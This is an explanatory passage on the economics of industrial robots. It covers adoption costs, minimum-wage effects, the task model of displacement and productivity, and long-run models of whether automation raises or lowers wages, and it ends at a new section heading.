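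Suppose the robot in the two-shift factory needs an operator all the time, and the firm hires one abroad for $6 an hour, about a quarter of what a local worker costs. Because the robot works at half speed, each hour of local work takes two hours of the operator's time. This adds $12 and brings the total to about $28, which makes the local worker cheaper again. If one operator could look after four robots, the extra cost would be $3 and the total about $19, so the firm would buy the robot.

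A slow robot that needs constant help therefore makes little financial sense, even if its operators are paid very little. Remote operation starts to save money when the robot can do most of the task alone and needs a person only when it gets stuck. The robot then does most of the local worker's job, and an operator in another country does the rest. The operator may get a better job than others available nearby, but demand for local workers falls as much as if the robot were fully automatic. A firm might also accept losses on operators for a while, because their movements can be used to train robots that need less help.

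### Higher wages bring more robots

The cost-saving formula includes the wage, so a change in pay can change how many robots firms buy. If the cost of a worker rises from $25 to $27.50 an hour, a robot that costs $26 per worker-hour becomes worth buying. The increase changes the decision only for firms near that threshold. A firm whose robot would cost $32 still won't buy one, and a firm whose robot costs $16 has probably bought one already.

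Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots*, measured this response in American manufacturing by linking records of robot imports to confidential US Census Bureau data for 1992 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data covered about 240,000 single-plant firms. The researchers counted a firm as a robot user once it began importing robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland.

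A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the mean. If 50 firms in 10,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would with the increase.

States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, and a booming state might raise its minimum wage just when its factories are expanding. The researchers therefore compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where the local economies are similar but the minimum wage laws differ. In this comparison, a 10% increase in the minimum wage went with 8.4% more robot adoption, and the result held after accounting for firm size, age and industry.

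The border comparison makes regional differences an unlikely explanation for the result. But the data probably miss some robot users, because a factory that bought a Japanese robot from an American dealer would not show up as an importer. Limiting the sample to firms with one plant also excludes the big carmakers, which are among the heaviest users of robots. And a minimum wage directly raises only the lowest pay, so firms might respond differently if skilled welders became more expensive.

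Studies from other countries have found similar results. *The Impact of Minimum Wage Shock on Robot Adaption in Turkey* (Akgunduz, Aytun and Cilasun, 2024) examines the 33.5% rise in Turkey's minimum wage in 2016. According to Lichtenberg, medium and large firms responded by using more robots, particularly in industries with many blue-collar workers doing routine tasks. In China, researchers found that a higher minimum wage made firms, especially productive and privately owned ones, more likely to adopt robots between 2008 and 2012. When Germany introduced a national minimum wage in 2015, the plants most likely to adopt robots were those with many workers in simple, routine manual jobs.

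Some workers might accept lower pay to stay cheaper than a robot, but a minimum wage limits how far their pay can fall. The employer may then buy the robot and cut jobs or hours. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not measure how many workers lost work after the robots came or what workers earned later.

Wages are only one influence on whether firms install robots. China installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, although its factory wages are well below those in Germany or the United States. The IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago, according to Xinhua. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in the country in 2025. State support or cheap local robots would lower the rental cost in the formula, so a robot could pay off even where wages are lower.

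### Why simple comparisons of robots and pay mislead

Comparing wages in places that have many robots with wages in places that have few can give the wrong answer about how robots affect pay, because high wages are also a reason to buy robots. South Korea, Singapore and Germany have the highest robot densities in the world, and wages in all three are high by world standards, but this doesn't show that robots raised them.

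The error can be large enough to reverse the result. Suppose workers cost $30 an hour in one town and $20 in another, for reasons unrelated to robots. Robots that cost $25 for each hour of labour they replace save money only in the first town, so only its factories buy them. Demand for workers there falls, and their cost drops to $28 an hour. Someone who then compares the towns will find pay $8 higher in the one with robots and may conclude that robots raised it, when they lowered it by $2.

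Tracking the same town over several years doesn't show whether robots changed wages, because something else may have affected both. When orders are strong, a factory may raise pay to attract staff and buy robots because it can't find enough people. A simple comparison would then suggest that the robots raised pay. It could also wrongly suggest that robots held wages down if, for example, a furniture maker losing customers to cheap imports froze wages and automated to survive.

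Brynjolfsson and colleagues could separate cause from effect because legislators set the minimum wage, and similar firms on either side of the border faced different laws. Measuring the effect of robots on pay requires a change in robots that wages did not cause, such as a technical advance abroad that makes robots better at welding. That advance would reach a town full of car plants sooner than a town full of bakeries, whatever the two towns paid their workers.

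## How automating a task raises or lowers pay

Robots displace workers but also make production cheaper, and their net effect on wages depends on which effect is larger. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the task model, a way to compare the two that many later studies build on.

### Who does each task

Making a shirt takes design, fibre production, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and other tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat everything an economy produces as a list of such tasks, ranked by how good people are at each one compared with machines. Spinning might rank near the bottom and design near the top. Technology determines the point on the list below which machines can do the tasks and above which only people can. Progress in robotics moves that point up.

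The basic model assumes that machines are cheaper than people at every task below the boundary, so machines do those tasks and people do the rest.

The wage then depends on what employers will pay for the tasks that people still do. Their total spending on labour is

total pay = value of output × labour share.

If the number of people in work stays the same, the average wage rises and falls in proportion to total pay. In practice, part of a fall in total pay may come from job losses, and the model does not determine how much.

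### Displacement, productivity and composition

Suppose robots take over welding and displace the welders. This displacement effect always lowers the industry's labour share, because more of its tasks now earn money for the owners of machines.

The productivity effect, the extra demand for workers in the remaining tasks, depends on how much money the robot saves. If a welder costs 300 a day and a robot does the same work for 200, the plant saves a third of the cost. If the robot costs 295, the welder still loses the task, but cars hardly get any cheaper.

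Automation also has a composition effect. When automation in one industry shifts spending towards another, demand for workers rises if the growing industry spends a larger share of its income on labour, and falls if it spends a smaller share.

Acemoglu and Restrepo illustrate this with American farming, which made up about a third of the economy when horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread. Labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870, but demand for labour in the whole economy rose. Production and jobs moved from farms to industry, which paid out a larger share of its income in wages. Labour's share of industrial income also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890, as factories and offices created new kinds of jobs.

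Robots probably have no such composition effect to limit the harm to wages. In their study of robots in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo found a correlation of only 0.1 between an industry's labour share in 1992 and its later use of robots. Robots were not much more common in industries that relied heavily on labour, so moving spending between industries would do little for wages either way.

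### The wage change in the simplest case

With a few more simplifications, it is possible to calculate whether displacement or productivity has the larger effect. Suppose that all tasks have equal weight, meaning that each receives the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. All workers are identical, and there are fixed numbers of workers, L, and robots, K. Robots do a share t of the tasks and people do the rest. If one unit of either can do one unit of a task, each robot task gets K/t and each human task gets L/(1 − t). Output, Y, is then

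ln Y = t × ln(K/t) + (1 − t) × ln(L/(1 − t)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A rise of 0.01 in the logarithm of a quantity means that the quantity has grown by about 1%.

Because each task receives the same share of spending, robot owners get a share t of all income and workers get 1 − t. Dividing by the number of workers or robots gives the labour cost of a unit of a task, w, and its robot cost, r:

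w = (1 − t) × Y/L

r = t × Y/K

Now let robots take over slightly more tasks. For each unit rise in t, ln Y rises by ln(K/t) − ln(L/(1 − t)), which equals ln(w/r), as dividing w by r shows. Meanwhile labour's share shrinks in proportion by 1/(1 − t). Wages depend on output and on labour's share of it, so the proportional change in the wage for each unit rise in t is

ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − t).

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect.

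Take t = 0.30, so workers receive 70% of income. If robots take over one more percentage point of the tasks, labour's share drops to 69%, which on its own would lower the wage by about 1.43%. How much of this workers win back depends on how cheap the robots are:

| Worker's cost ÷ robot's cost | Cost saving | Productivity effect | Displacement effect | Change in wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 30% | +0.36% | −1.43% | −1.1% |
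| 2.69 | 63% | +0.99% | −1.43% | −0.44% |
| 4.17 | 76% | +1.43% | −1.43% | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | +1.79% | −1.43% | +0.36% |

A robot has to cut costs by about 76% before automating another task raises the wage. But a firm that compares only costs will buy a robot if it saves anything. The robot in the two-shift factory described earlier saved 35%, so it was worth buying. If such robots took over another percentage point of the economy's tasks, the wage would fall by about 1%.

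The owners of the robots gain in every row. At a ratio of 2.69, total output grows by about 1% and the owners' share of it rises from 30% to 31%, so their income grows by about 4.3%. Workers lose income, but less than the owners gain.

With a fixed number of robots, each further step in automation also raises pay by less than the one before. Spreading the same robots over more tasks makes them scarcer and more expensive to rent, so the cost saving shrinks. If the ratio is 6 when robots do 30% of the tasks, it falls to about 4.8 when they do 35%. The wage stops rising at about that point, and automating more tasks lowers it.

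### So-so automation

A mediocre robot is worse for wages than an excellent one. Both displace the same workers, but the excellent robot makes production much cheaper and so creates more demand for labour elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that "so-so technologies" threaten jobs and wages more than brilliant ones do, because they replace workers while saving little money and so create little new demand for labour. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced staff although people generally consider it poor.

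The same robot can be so-so in one country and excellent in another, because the saving depends on wages. Where labour is scarce and well paid, replacing a worker saves a lot. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have had better effects in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is ageing fast, than in the United States. Where wages are low, the robot may only just pay for itself, and it is then more likely to reduce the demand for labour.

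Taxes can encourage so-so automation too. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that the US tax code subsidises equipment and taxes employment. A firm may then buy a robot that, without the tax advantage, would cost more than a worker. The workers lose the task, and the economy gains no productivity to offset their loss.

Once robots have taken over a task, making them better at it raises wages, because production becomes cheaper and workers lose no further tasks. In the example, suppose the robots that save 30% take over one percentage point of the tasks and the wage falls by 1.1%. If engineers later improve the robots until a worker costs six times as much as a robot, output rises by another 1.43%, and the wage ends up 0.36% higher than before the robots came. A technology can therefore lower pay when it arrives and raise it years later, and workers who retire in between see only the loss.

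Better tools don't always raise workers' pay. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, consider tools that make a group of workers more productive at what they already do, such as a better drill. The workers can drill more holes, but if customers don't want many more, the price of drilling falls. Much of the benefit then goes to everyone else, and the workers' pay can even fall.

### New tasks

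If technology only automated existing tasks, people would crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and labour's share of income would keep falling. The model therefore also includes new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in demand for workers the reinstatement effect. In their model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and labour's share of income.

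They estimated how far new tasks had offset displacement in American industries since the Second World War. The figures show the yearly effect on total private-sector pay per head of population:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| New tasks | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Growth in total pay per head | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the first four decades, new tasks almost exactly offset displacement, and pay grew as fast as productivity. In the next three, displacement sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly, which reduced the demand for labour by about 10% in total. But slower productivity growth did more to hold pay back, and it would have done some harm even if new tasks had still offset displacement.

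These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share and removed the part that the prices of labour and capital could explain. They counted the rest as displacement if the share had fallen and as new tasks if it had risen. They acknowledge that the labour share would also fall if firms gained the power to charge higher prices, and that they would then wrongly attribute the fall to automation. But the results fit other evidence that industries using more robots tended to shift away from labour, and those with many new job titles towards it.

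Job titles are a more direct way to find new tasks. The US Census Bureau indexes the occupations people write on their forms and adds a title when enough people report it. It added "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index in *New Frontiers* (2024) and estimated that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

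That figure is probably too high, because they had to assume that if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers had them. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead used what individual workers had written on their forms. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970, whereas the older method gave about a third. New work is still common, but people move into it more slowly than the earlier estimates implied.

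In a 2024 study, Autor and colleagues found no general link between automation and the creation of new jobs, although robots do need programmers and repairers. They compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations, and separated inventions that could do a job's tasks from those that improved or extended what the job produced. A machine that sorts post is an example of the first kind, and a method of strengthening fingernails is an example of the second, because it gives nail technicians something new to sell. New job titles appeared where there were more inventions of the second kind. Inventions that automated tasks reduced employment in the affected occupations and did not lead to new titles there.

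Nothing guarantees that new tasks will replace the work that robots take over. For forty years after the Second World War, new tasks added as much work as automation removed, but they came from other inventions and from changes in what people wanted to buy. An ageing population, for example, needs more carers whether or not factories buy robots.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The worked example assumes a fixed number of robots, which is reasonable over a year or two but not over several decades. Later models drop this assumption. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, firms in a small country rent as much equipment as they want at the world market price, so automating more tasks brings in more machines instead of spreading the existing ones across more tasks. In the worked example, 1% more robots would raise the wage by 0.3%, so building enough of them can turn a loss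 for the average worker into a gain.

Acemoglu and colleagues give three conditions under which automation must raise the average wage: firms can get any number of machines at a constant cost, all markets are competitive, and doubling all inputs doubles output. The gain equals the cost saving on the newly automated tasks, weighted by their share of the economy, so it is close to zero for so-so automation, which barely lowers costs.

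Automation can raise the average wage and still lower some workers' pay. *Tasks At Work* divides workers into groups that are good at different tasks. The whole economy shares the productivity effect, but displacement falls first on the group whose tasks the machines take, and that group's real wage drops if the cost saving is small enough. Using data on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a group's relative wage fell by 12% as a result of losing 10% of its tasks to automation, and rose by 8.5% as a result of gaining 10% more tasks through new work. These figures compare groups, so they don't show whether anyone's real wage fell.

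The assumption of equal weights also matters, because it means that when a task becomes cheaper, customers buy just enough more of it to keep their spending on it unchanged. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) examines other cases in a model where data makes machines steadily more productive. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, like designing and welding a car, the effects of displacement and productivity cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate. Wages keep growing if firms can easily replace one task with more of another, because some tasks are then never automated.

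The assumption of competitive markets is perhaps the least realistic. In a competitive market, identical workers earn the same everywhere, so a welder displaced by a robot loses only as much pay as all other workers do. In practice, some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and someone who loses such a job to a robot also loses that extra pay.

### Sinking pay and poor work

In the task model, displaced workers earn more than Wiener's ceiling allows by moving to tasks that robots can't do. In the example where robots do 30% of the tasks, people still earn 2.69 times what a robot costs for the same amount of work. Their pay can fall as more of them move into the remaining tasks, but it stays above the robot's cost as long as there is enough work that only people can do.

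Busman's boast in *R.U.R.* that robots have become so cheap would be good news for workers in this model, if robots could do only some of the work. What ruins them is that Rossum's robots can do almost everything. With a fixed number of robots, the cost ratio at which automating another task leaves the wage unchanged rises steeply with the share of tasks that robots already do:

| Share of tasks robots already do | Cost ratio needed to keep the wage from falling |
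|---|---|
| 30% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 7.4 |
| 80% | 148 |
| 90% | about 22,000 |

When robots do 90% of the tasks, automating one more percentage point takes away a tenth of what workers still earn, and hardly any robot could be cheap enough to make up for that. Rossum's factory keeps building more robots, which would help wages as long as there were still tasks that only people could do.

The evidence gives less support to the claim that only poor or invented work will remain. In the task model, displaced workers move to tasks that customers pay for, unlike Vonnegut's road gangs, who do work that nobody needs. New work also tends to pay slightly better than old work. In a 2026 study, Autor and colleagues found that people in new kinds of jobs earned about 1.8% more than people of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county. The difference was almost 4% for jobs linked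 to new technology. It was also larger for recent job titles than for titles from the 1970s, which paid slightly less than older work, perhaps because more people had learned to do those jobs.

But new work goes disproportionately to young and educated people. In 1950, more than four in ten workers in new kinds of jobs were in production or in clerical and administrative work, which paid middling wages. In 2011–2023, a similar share were professionals or managers. According to *New Frontiers*, new work for people without a college education has shifted since 1980 from middle-paid jobs towards low-paid personal and health services. A machinist like Rudy Hertz, who had no degree and was in his fifties when a tape replaced him, would have had a poor chance of getting one of the better new jobs.

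## Whether robots can lower the average wage in the long run

If the number of robots is fixed, automating another task can easily lower the average wage. Over several decades, firms can build more robots, and the effect on the average wage then depends largely on how much people save to pay for them. Some economists have proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, the average wage must rise. Others have built models of immiseration, in which better robots leave later generations worse off.

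### The optimists' theorem

People who predict that machines will impoverish workers often argue without a model of the whole economy. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) built a general one, with any number of goods and types of worker, to find out when better technology could lower wages. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they assume that markets are competitive and that doubling all inputs doubles output. They also assume that the interest rate stays constant, so the yearly cost of a machine changes only if its purchase price does.

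Under these assumptions, at least one group of workers must gain from any improvement in technology. If everybody's money wage stays the same while robots make furniture cheaper to produce, competition lowers the price of furniture and of anything firms use furniture to make. Other prices don't rise, because wages and the interest rate haven't changed, so the same money buys more.

All workers gain if they are alike, but if they differ, some can lose, and the average wage can in principle fall too. Caselli and Manning prove that the average wage rises as long as investment goods, such as machines and factory buildings, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that their relative price has fallen.

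The relative price matters because the owners of machines compete with workers for the gains. When new machines become cheaper, the old ones earn their owners less, leaving more of the extra output for workers. Caselli and Manning also construct a case in which the average wage falls because a new technology makes machines far more useful for producing consumer goods but no easier to build. Machines become more expensive, the workers who build them earn more, and the owners' income can grow by more than the increase in output. Caselli and Manning do not present this case as realistic.

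The economist Herbert Simon published the central result in 1965, according to the economics blog Digitopoly. His version has only one good, which people can consume or use as equipment. Suppose producing 100 units takes 50 hours of work and 50 units of equipment, which wears out in the process. At an interest rate of 10%, the equipment costs 55 units. That leaves 45 units for the workers, or 0.90 units an hour.

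Suppose a new technique needs only 30 hours of work but 60 units of equipment. At the old wage it costs 93 instead of 100, so producers adopt it and compete for workers, which raises the wage until the profit is gone. The equipment costs 66, which leaves 34 for 30 hours of work, or 1.13 an hour. The technique replaces 40% of the labour in each unit and raises the wage by about a quarter.

But each hour of work now requires twice as much equipment. If people don't save enough to provide it, producers bid up the interest rate. At a rate of 25%, the equipment costs 75 and the wage drops to 0.83, below where it started. Simon thought this was the only way technology could lower real wages.

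Caselli and Manning add a few other ways wages could fall. The gains could go to the owners of some other scarce input, such as a rare metal that robots need, instead of to workers. Firms could also gain market power and raise their prices further above cost. And because the theorem compares economies that have finished adjusting, wages could fall for years during the adjustment.

### When firms can get as many robots as they want

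The task model from the previous section gives a similar result once the number of robots can grow. Suppose that firms can rent any number of robots at a constant cost of r = 0.5 units of output each. Robot owners still receive a share t of output, so the amount of robot work in each automated task, K/t, equals Y/r. Putting this into the formula for output gives the wage:

ln w = t ÷ (1 − t) × ln(1/r).

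If robots take over one more percentage point of the tasks, the results are:

| | Robots do 30% of tasks | Robots do 31% of tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots per worker | 1.154 | 1.227 | +6.3% |
| Output per worker | 1.923 | 1.979 | +2.9% |
| Labour share | 70% | 69% | −1 point |
| Wage | 1.346 | 1.365 | +1.4% |

A worker costs 2.69 times as much as a robot at the start. At that ratio, the wage fell by 0.44% when the number of robots was fixed. In the long run it rises by 1.4%, because firms rent 6.3% more robots instead of spreading the existing ones more thinly. A robot that saves only 30% would still raise the wage by about 0.5%.

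*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* makes the same comparison in a more detailed model. A wave of automation raises the wage by 2.8% if firms can rent equipment at a constant world price, but lowers it by 9 to 10% if the amount of equipment cannot grow. In the second case, firms compete for the existing machines and push up the rent, which shrinks the cost saving from 20% to 3 or 4%.

Real economies are probably somewhere in between. The economist Ben Moll wrote in a comment on Digitopoly's article that he, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo had overturned the optimistic result by assuming that the supply of capital responds less than perfectly to its price.

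### The labour share that maximises wages

Autor and Kausik give a different reason for optimism. A lower labour share can go with higher output, so the average wage may be highest at some share between zero and 100%. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximising share depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. If the actual share is higher, automation that reduces it will raise the average wage.

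They estimate that the actual labour share is too high in all twelve countries they examined. In the United States, they estimate, a 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example) raises the average wage by 2.4%. The US share fell by about 0.1% a year between 1954 and 2019. That would have added about 0.24% a year to wages, which is the basis for their figure of 16% of US wage growth.

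These estimates depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital. The simplest version of their formula is

output per hour = A × k^(1 − λ),

where k is capital per hour of work, λ is the labour share and A is overall productivity. The wage is then highest when λ = 1 ÷ ln k. With $180 of capital per hour, that is a labour share of 19%. Counted in cents, the same capital is 18,000 per hour, and the best share is 10%. Counted in thousands of dollars it is 0.18, whose logarithm is negative, and the wage is highest when labour receives everything.

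The full formula has the same problem. The American estimate of 2.4% corresponds to a labour share of 62% and about $180 of capital per hour. Changing only the unit gives these results:

| Unit of capital | Capital per hour | Effect on the wage of a 1% fall in the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 18,000 | +5.7% |
| Dollars | 180 | +2.4% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.18 | −2.0% |

Autor and Kausik could refit their equation in the new units, which would change its one estimated coefficient. But the coefficient would have to be more than a hundred times its published value to make the last figure positive. A coefficient that large would mean firms can hardly ever replace workers with machines, which contradicts the studies Autor and Kausik cite. Their reported margins of error do not solve this problem either, because they cover only the uncertainty in the coefficient.

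The problem comes from holding A constant while the labour share changes. If equipment is measured in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, A must be multiplied by 1,000^(1 − λ) to keep output the same. An A that is constant when equipment is measured in dollars therefore varies with the labour share when it is measured in thousands of dollars. Measuring in dollars in effect treats a dollar's worth of equipment as equivalent to an hour of work, for no economic reason. The task model avoids this problem because it measures robots and workers by how much of a task each can do.

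The theorem about a wage-maximising labour share still holds, but the estimates cannot show whether actual labour shares are above or below that share. The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence that automation has raised wages, even if markets are competitive.

### When savings come out of wages

In *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) start from Domin's forecast in *R.U.R.* that cheap goods would end poverty, and ask whether it would have held if the robots had not revolted.

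In one model, people work when young, save a fixed part of their wages and live on the savings when old. Firms can produce goods either with workers and ordinary machines or with robots alone. Savers invest in ordinary machines or robots, whichever earns more. When robots improve, savers move money out of ordinary machines until these are scarce enough to earn as much as robots do. Each worker then has fewer machines to work with, so produces less and earns less.

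An example with their formulas shows how this affects successive generations. Suppose that the young save 30% of their wages and that machines receive a third of the income from ordinary production. At first, money invested in robots doubles over a generation. Then better robots arrive and it triples. With the original wage set at 100, the results are:

| | Before | When better robots arrive | A generation later |
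|---|---|---|---|
| Savings invested in ordinary machines | 25 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Savings invested in robots | 5 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| Wages of the young | 100 | 82 | 82 |
| Income of the old | 60 | 90 | 73 |
| Total output | 160 | 172 | 155 |

Output jumps at first, because old people still own what they saved from high wages. Then it drops below its original level, because young people with lower wages have saved less. People who were about to retire when the robots improved do best, with 100 in wages and 90 in old age. Everyone born later has 18% less to spend when young and 22% more when old. By the model's measure of well-being, that is as bad as losing about 8% of their consumption throughout life.

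In the model in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018), more saving would not restore the wage, because the wage does not depend on the total amount of capital. Any extra savings would go into robots.

A tax can make every generation better off. In the example, the government could take 18 from the old and give it to the young, who would again have 100 and save 30. The old would keep about 72, which is more than the 60 they had before. Sachs and colleagues simulate such a policy with a tax of about 70% on income from capital.

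In a second version of the model, people also provide services that robots cannot. Moderate improvements in robots still do harm, but very large ones can do good. Once robots make all the goods they can, every worker has moved into services. Better robots then make people richer, so they want more services, and wages rise with the price of those services. Workers save more from their higher wages, and the economy can keep growing. Sachs and colleagues describe the pattern as a "noisy U", in which well-being falls as robots improve and later recovers.

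The recovery requires very productive robots. With the saving rate and other figures from the first simulation, the formula gives lasting growth only if money invested in robots grows more than 7.6-fold within a generation, or about 7% a year over thirty years.

### Wages that fall first and rise later

In practice, workers do not do most of the saving. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, point out that most American wage earners live pay cheque to pay cheque. In their model only the owners of capital save, so a fall in wages does not reduce saving.

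In some models, robots also make other equipment more useful. Because robots add to the supply of labour, they make it worthwhile to build more factories, vehicles and offices, which eventually raises the demand for people too. This never happens in the model of Sachs and colleagues, because robots there work without any other equipment.

How the average wage changes over time depends on how easily robots replace people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 2.5 means that when robot work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, firms use 2.5% more of it relative to human work. In one of the paper's more optimistic scenarios, the elasticity is 2.5 and robots gradually become three times as productive. Investors put money into robots instead of other equipment, so the stock of other equipment shrinks by 4% in five years and takes fourteen years to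 recover. The average wage stays below its starting level for twenty years. In the long run it rises by 24%, while output rises by 71% and the labour share drops from 61% to 44%.

If the stock of other equipment had stayed constant, the wage would have ended up 11% lower. The long-run gain therefore depends on owners continuing to invest.

If robots are better substitutes for people, workers lose more at first and gain more later. In a version of the model where robots compete for only some tasks, raising the elasticity of substitution from 2.5 to 5 increases the largest wage cut from 5% to 21% and extends the period of low pay from 27 years to 38. The long-run gain grows from about 20% to 71%. With an elasticity of 10 and robots that become 50% more productive, wages take 142 years to recover, and if robots can replace people perfectly in everything, wages never recover.

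These results come from simulations, and nobody has measured the elasticity directly. Berg and colleagues infer from past American data that it may be between about 2 and 3, but expect it to be higher for future machines. Their long-run result agrees with Caselli and Manning's theorem, because owners keep investing until the return on capital is back to normal. If wages take twenty or thirty years to recover, the recovery comes too late for a worker who is already forty.

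In Berg and colleagues' model, the average wage still rises in the long run when robots replace only less skilled workers, but those workers' pay falls by 26 to 56% in the scenarios the paper plots.

They calculate that the government could use transfers to protect workers' incomes during the twenty bad years in the more optimistic scenario. The transfers would cost at most 2.7% of GDP in any year and would still leave the owners better off.

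### Robots that take the first job

Robots can also affect pay by taking the jobs in which people learn. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models careers in which young workers do junior tasks and gain the experience they need for better-paid senior ones. In the model, other work requires no experience and pays the same throughout life.

When robots take over junior tasks but save hardly any money, junior pay falls and senior pay rises by the same amount. Lifetime pay in such a career stays the same, but workers receive more of it later, and people prefer to be paid early.

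Suppose a worker could earn 40 as a junior and 80 as a senior, or 56 in both periods in a job without a career. With interest of 50% between the two periods, both choices are worth 93 at the start of working life, so the worker might choose either. Automation then changes the career's pay to 35 followed by 85, which is worth less than 92. The worker now chooses the job without a career and produces 112 over a lifetime instead of 120. If enough people do this, the economy runs short of experienced workers and total output falls.

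In this model, workers receive all the output that remains after firms have paid for automation, so their average earnings fall when that output falls. Workers who are already senior gain, because they receive higher pay without having had low pay as juniors. Nobody in the model makes mistakes and markets work perfectly, so Asriyan and colleagues conclude that any policy to prevent the fall in output would hurt somebody.

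The effect reverses when robots save enough money, as actual robots probably do. Asriyan and colleagues fitted the model to the 1980 US economy and estimated that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. If robots yield a cost saving of 30%, as Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, total output in the model rises by 2.6%. It would rise by about 3.5% if workers chose careers that maximised their average pay over a lifetime. Output here includes unpaid work at home. GDP, which excludes that work, grows by only about 0.5% because 4.5% of people leave the labour force in the model.

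Data on American industries fit parts of this account. Industries in which robots threatened mainly younger workers' tasks lost more jobs after 1980 than others with similar overall exposure. Their workforces also grew older, and pay rose more steeply over a career. Where the bias towards younger workers' tasks was one standard deviation stronger, employment fell by about a further 10%. But employers in these industries could have cut young people's jobs for other reasons, and the comparison does not show whether total output or average pay fell.

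### Which assumptions decide the answer

The optimists and pessimists disagree most about saving. Better robots raise the return on capital. In Caselli and Manning's model, and in the long run in Berg and colleagues' model, people then save more until the return falls back to where it was. Capital is then plentiful, and workers receive much of the gain. In Sachs and colleagues' model, people save the same fraction of their wages whatever the return, so the return stays high and income shifts from labour to capital. Both results can be correct because Caselli and Manning assume a constant interest rate, and Sachs and colleagues do not.

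Industrial robots are too small a part of investment to have this effect today. Factories installed about 600,000 of them in 2025. At $150,000 each, the price in the earlier example, they would have cost $90 billion, while the world invests more than $25 trillion a year. Spending on robots therefore cannot have diverted much money from other machines. If robots ever became a large part of firms' investment, the supply of saving would matter far more.

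The models also differ in how easily robots can replace people. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI equipment always raises output per worker. It also raises the wage if production needs both people and machines, but lowers it if machines are perfect substitutes for people. The simplest model by Sachs and colleagues is close to the second case, with robots making exactly the same goods as workers. Their results are more hopeful when people can also sell something that robots cannot make.

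Experience matters only in the model of Asriyan and colleagues. Caselli and Manning assume either a fixed number of workers of each kind or people who choose freely among occupations at the start of their careers. If people choose freely, occupations that are unpleasant or need long training have to keep paying more than others, so all wages rise together. But workers can't choose freely between junior and senior jobs, because nobody can start in the senior one. It also matters which of the two jobs robots take over, because automating senior tasks raises junior pay, draws more people into these careers and increases output.

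Robots like those now in factories do a limited range of tasks and take up little of the world's savings, so they look unlikely to lower the average wage permanently. A fall lasting decades is easier to imagine, especially if robots improve quickly and investors neglect other investments.

### Cheap goods and missing buyers

These models partly support Domin's forecast. If robots lower costs and firms compete, prices fall relative to the average wage, and low money wages need not make people poor. But the price of every good also includes the cost of capital. In the simplest model of Sachs and colleagues, goods become more expensive relative to wages even though robots have improved, because savers demand a higher return.

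The models offer less support for the idea that workers without pay will leave firms without customers. *Robots Are Us* (2017), by Seth Benzell and co-authors, comes closest, concluding that smart machines can "undermine their customer base" and reduce demand over time. It recommends redistribution tailored to particular skills and generations, and warns that blunter measures, such as forcing companies to share their technology, can make things worse. In the related model of Sachs and colleagues, however, firms sell everything they produce, and later generations lose because less saving leads to less production.

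*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues more directly that firms lose customers when they replace workers. Suppose a worker costs 100 and spends 60 of it on the products of an industry with sixty equal firms. A machine can do the job for 80. The firm that buys the machine saves 20 and loses only 1 in sales, because the other 59 firms lose the rest. Every firm has the same reason to automate, and together they lose 60 in sales for every 20 they save.

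Falling wages slow this process. If layoffs push the worker's cost down to 90, the machine saves only 10, and firms have less reason to buy it. In the model, this reduces excess automation but does not eliminate it.

This version has the same weakness as Alexander's, because the industry loses sales only if the machine's maker and the firm's owners, who now receive the worker's 100, buy less from it than the worker did. If they save the difference and nobody borrows it to invest, sales fall and people lose their jobs. But if the money goes into new factories and equipment, it pays for the investment that eventually raises wages in the model of Berg and colleagues. People who worry about a shortage of buyers fear that robot owners will save too much, whereas in the model of Sachs and colleagues later generations are poorer because people save too little.

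## What happened to pay where robots were installed

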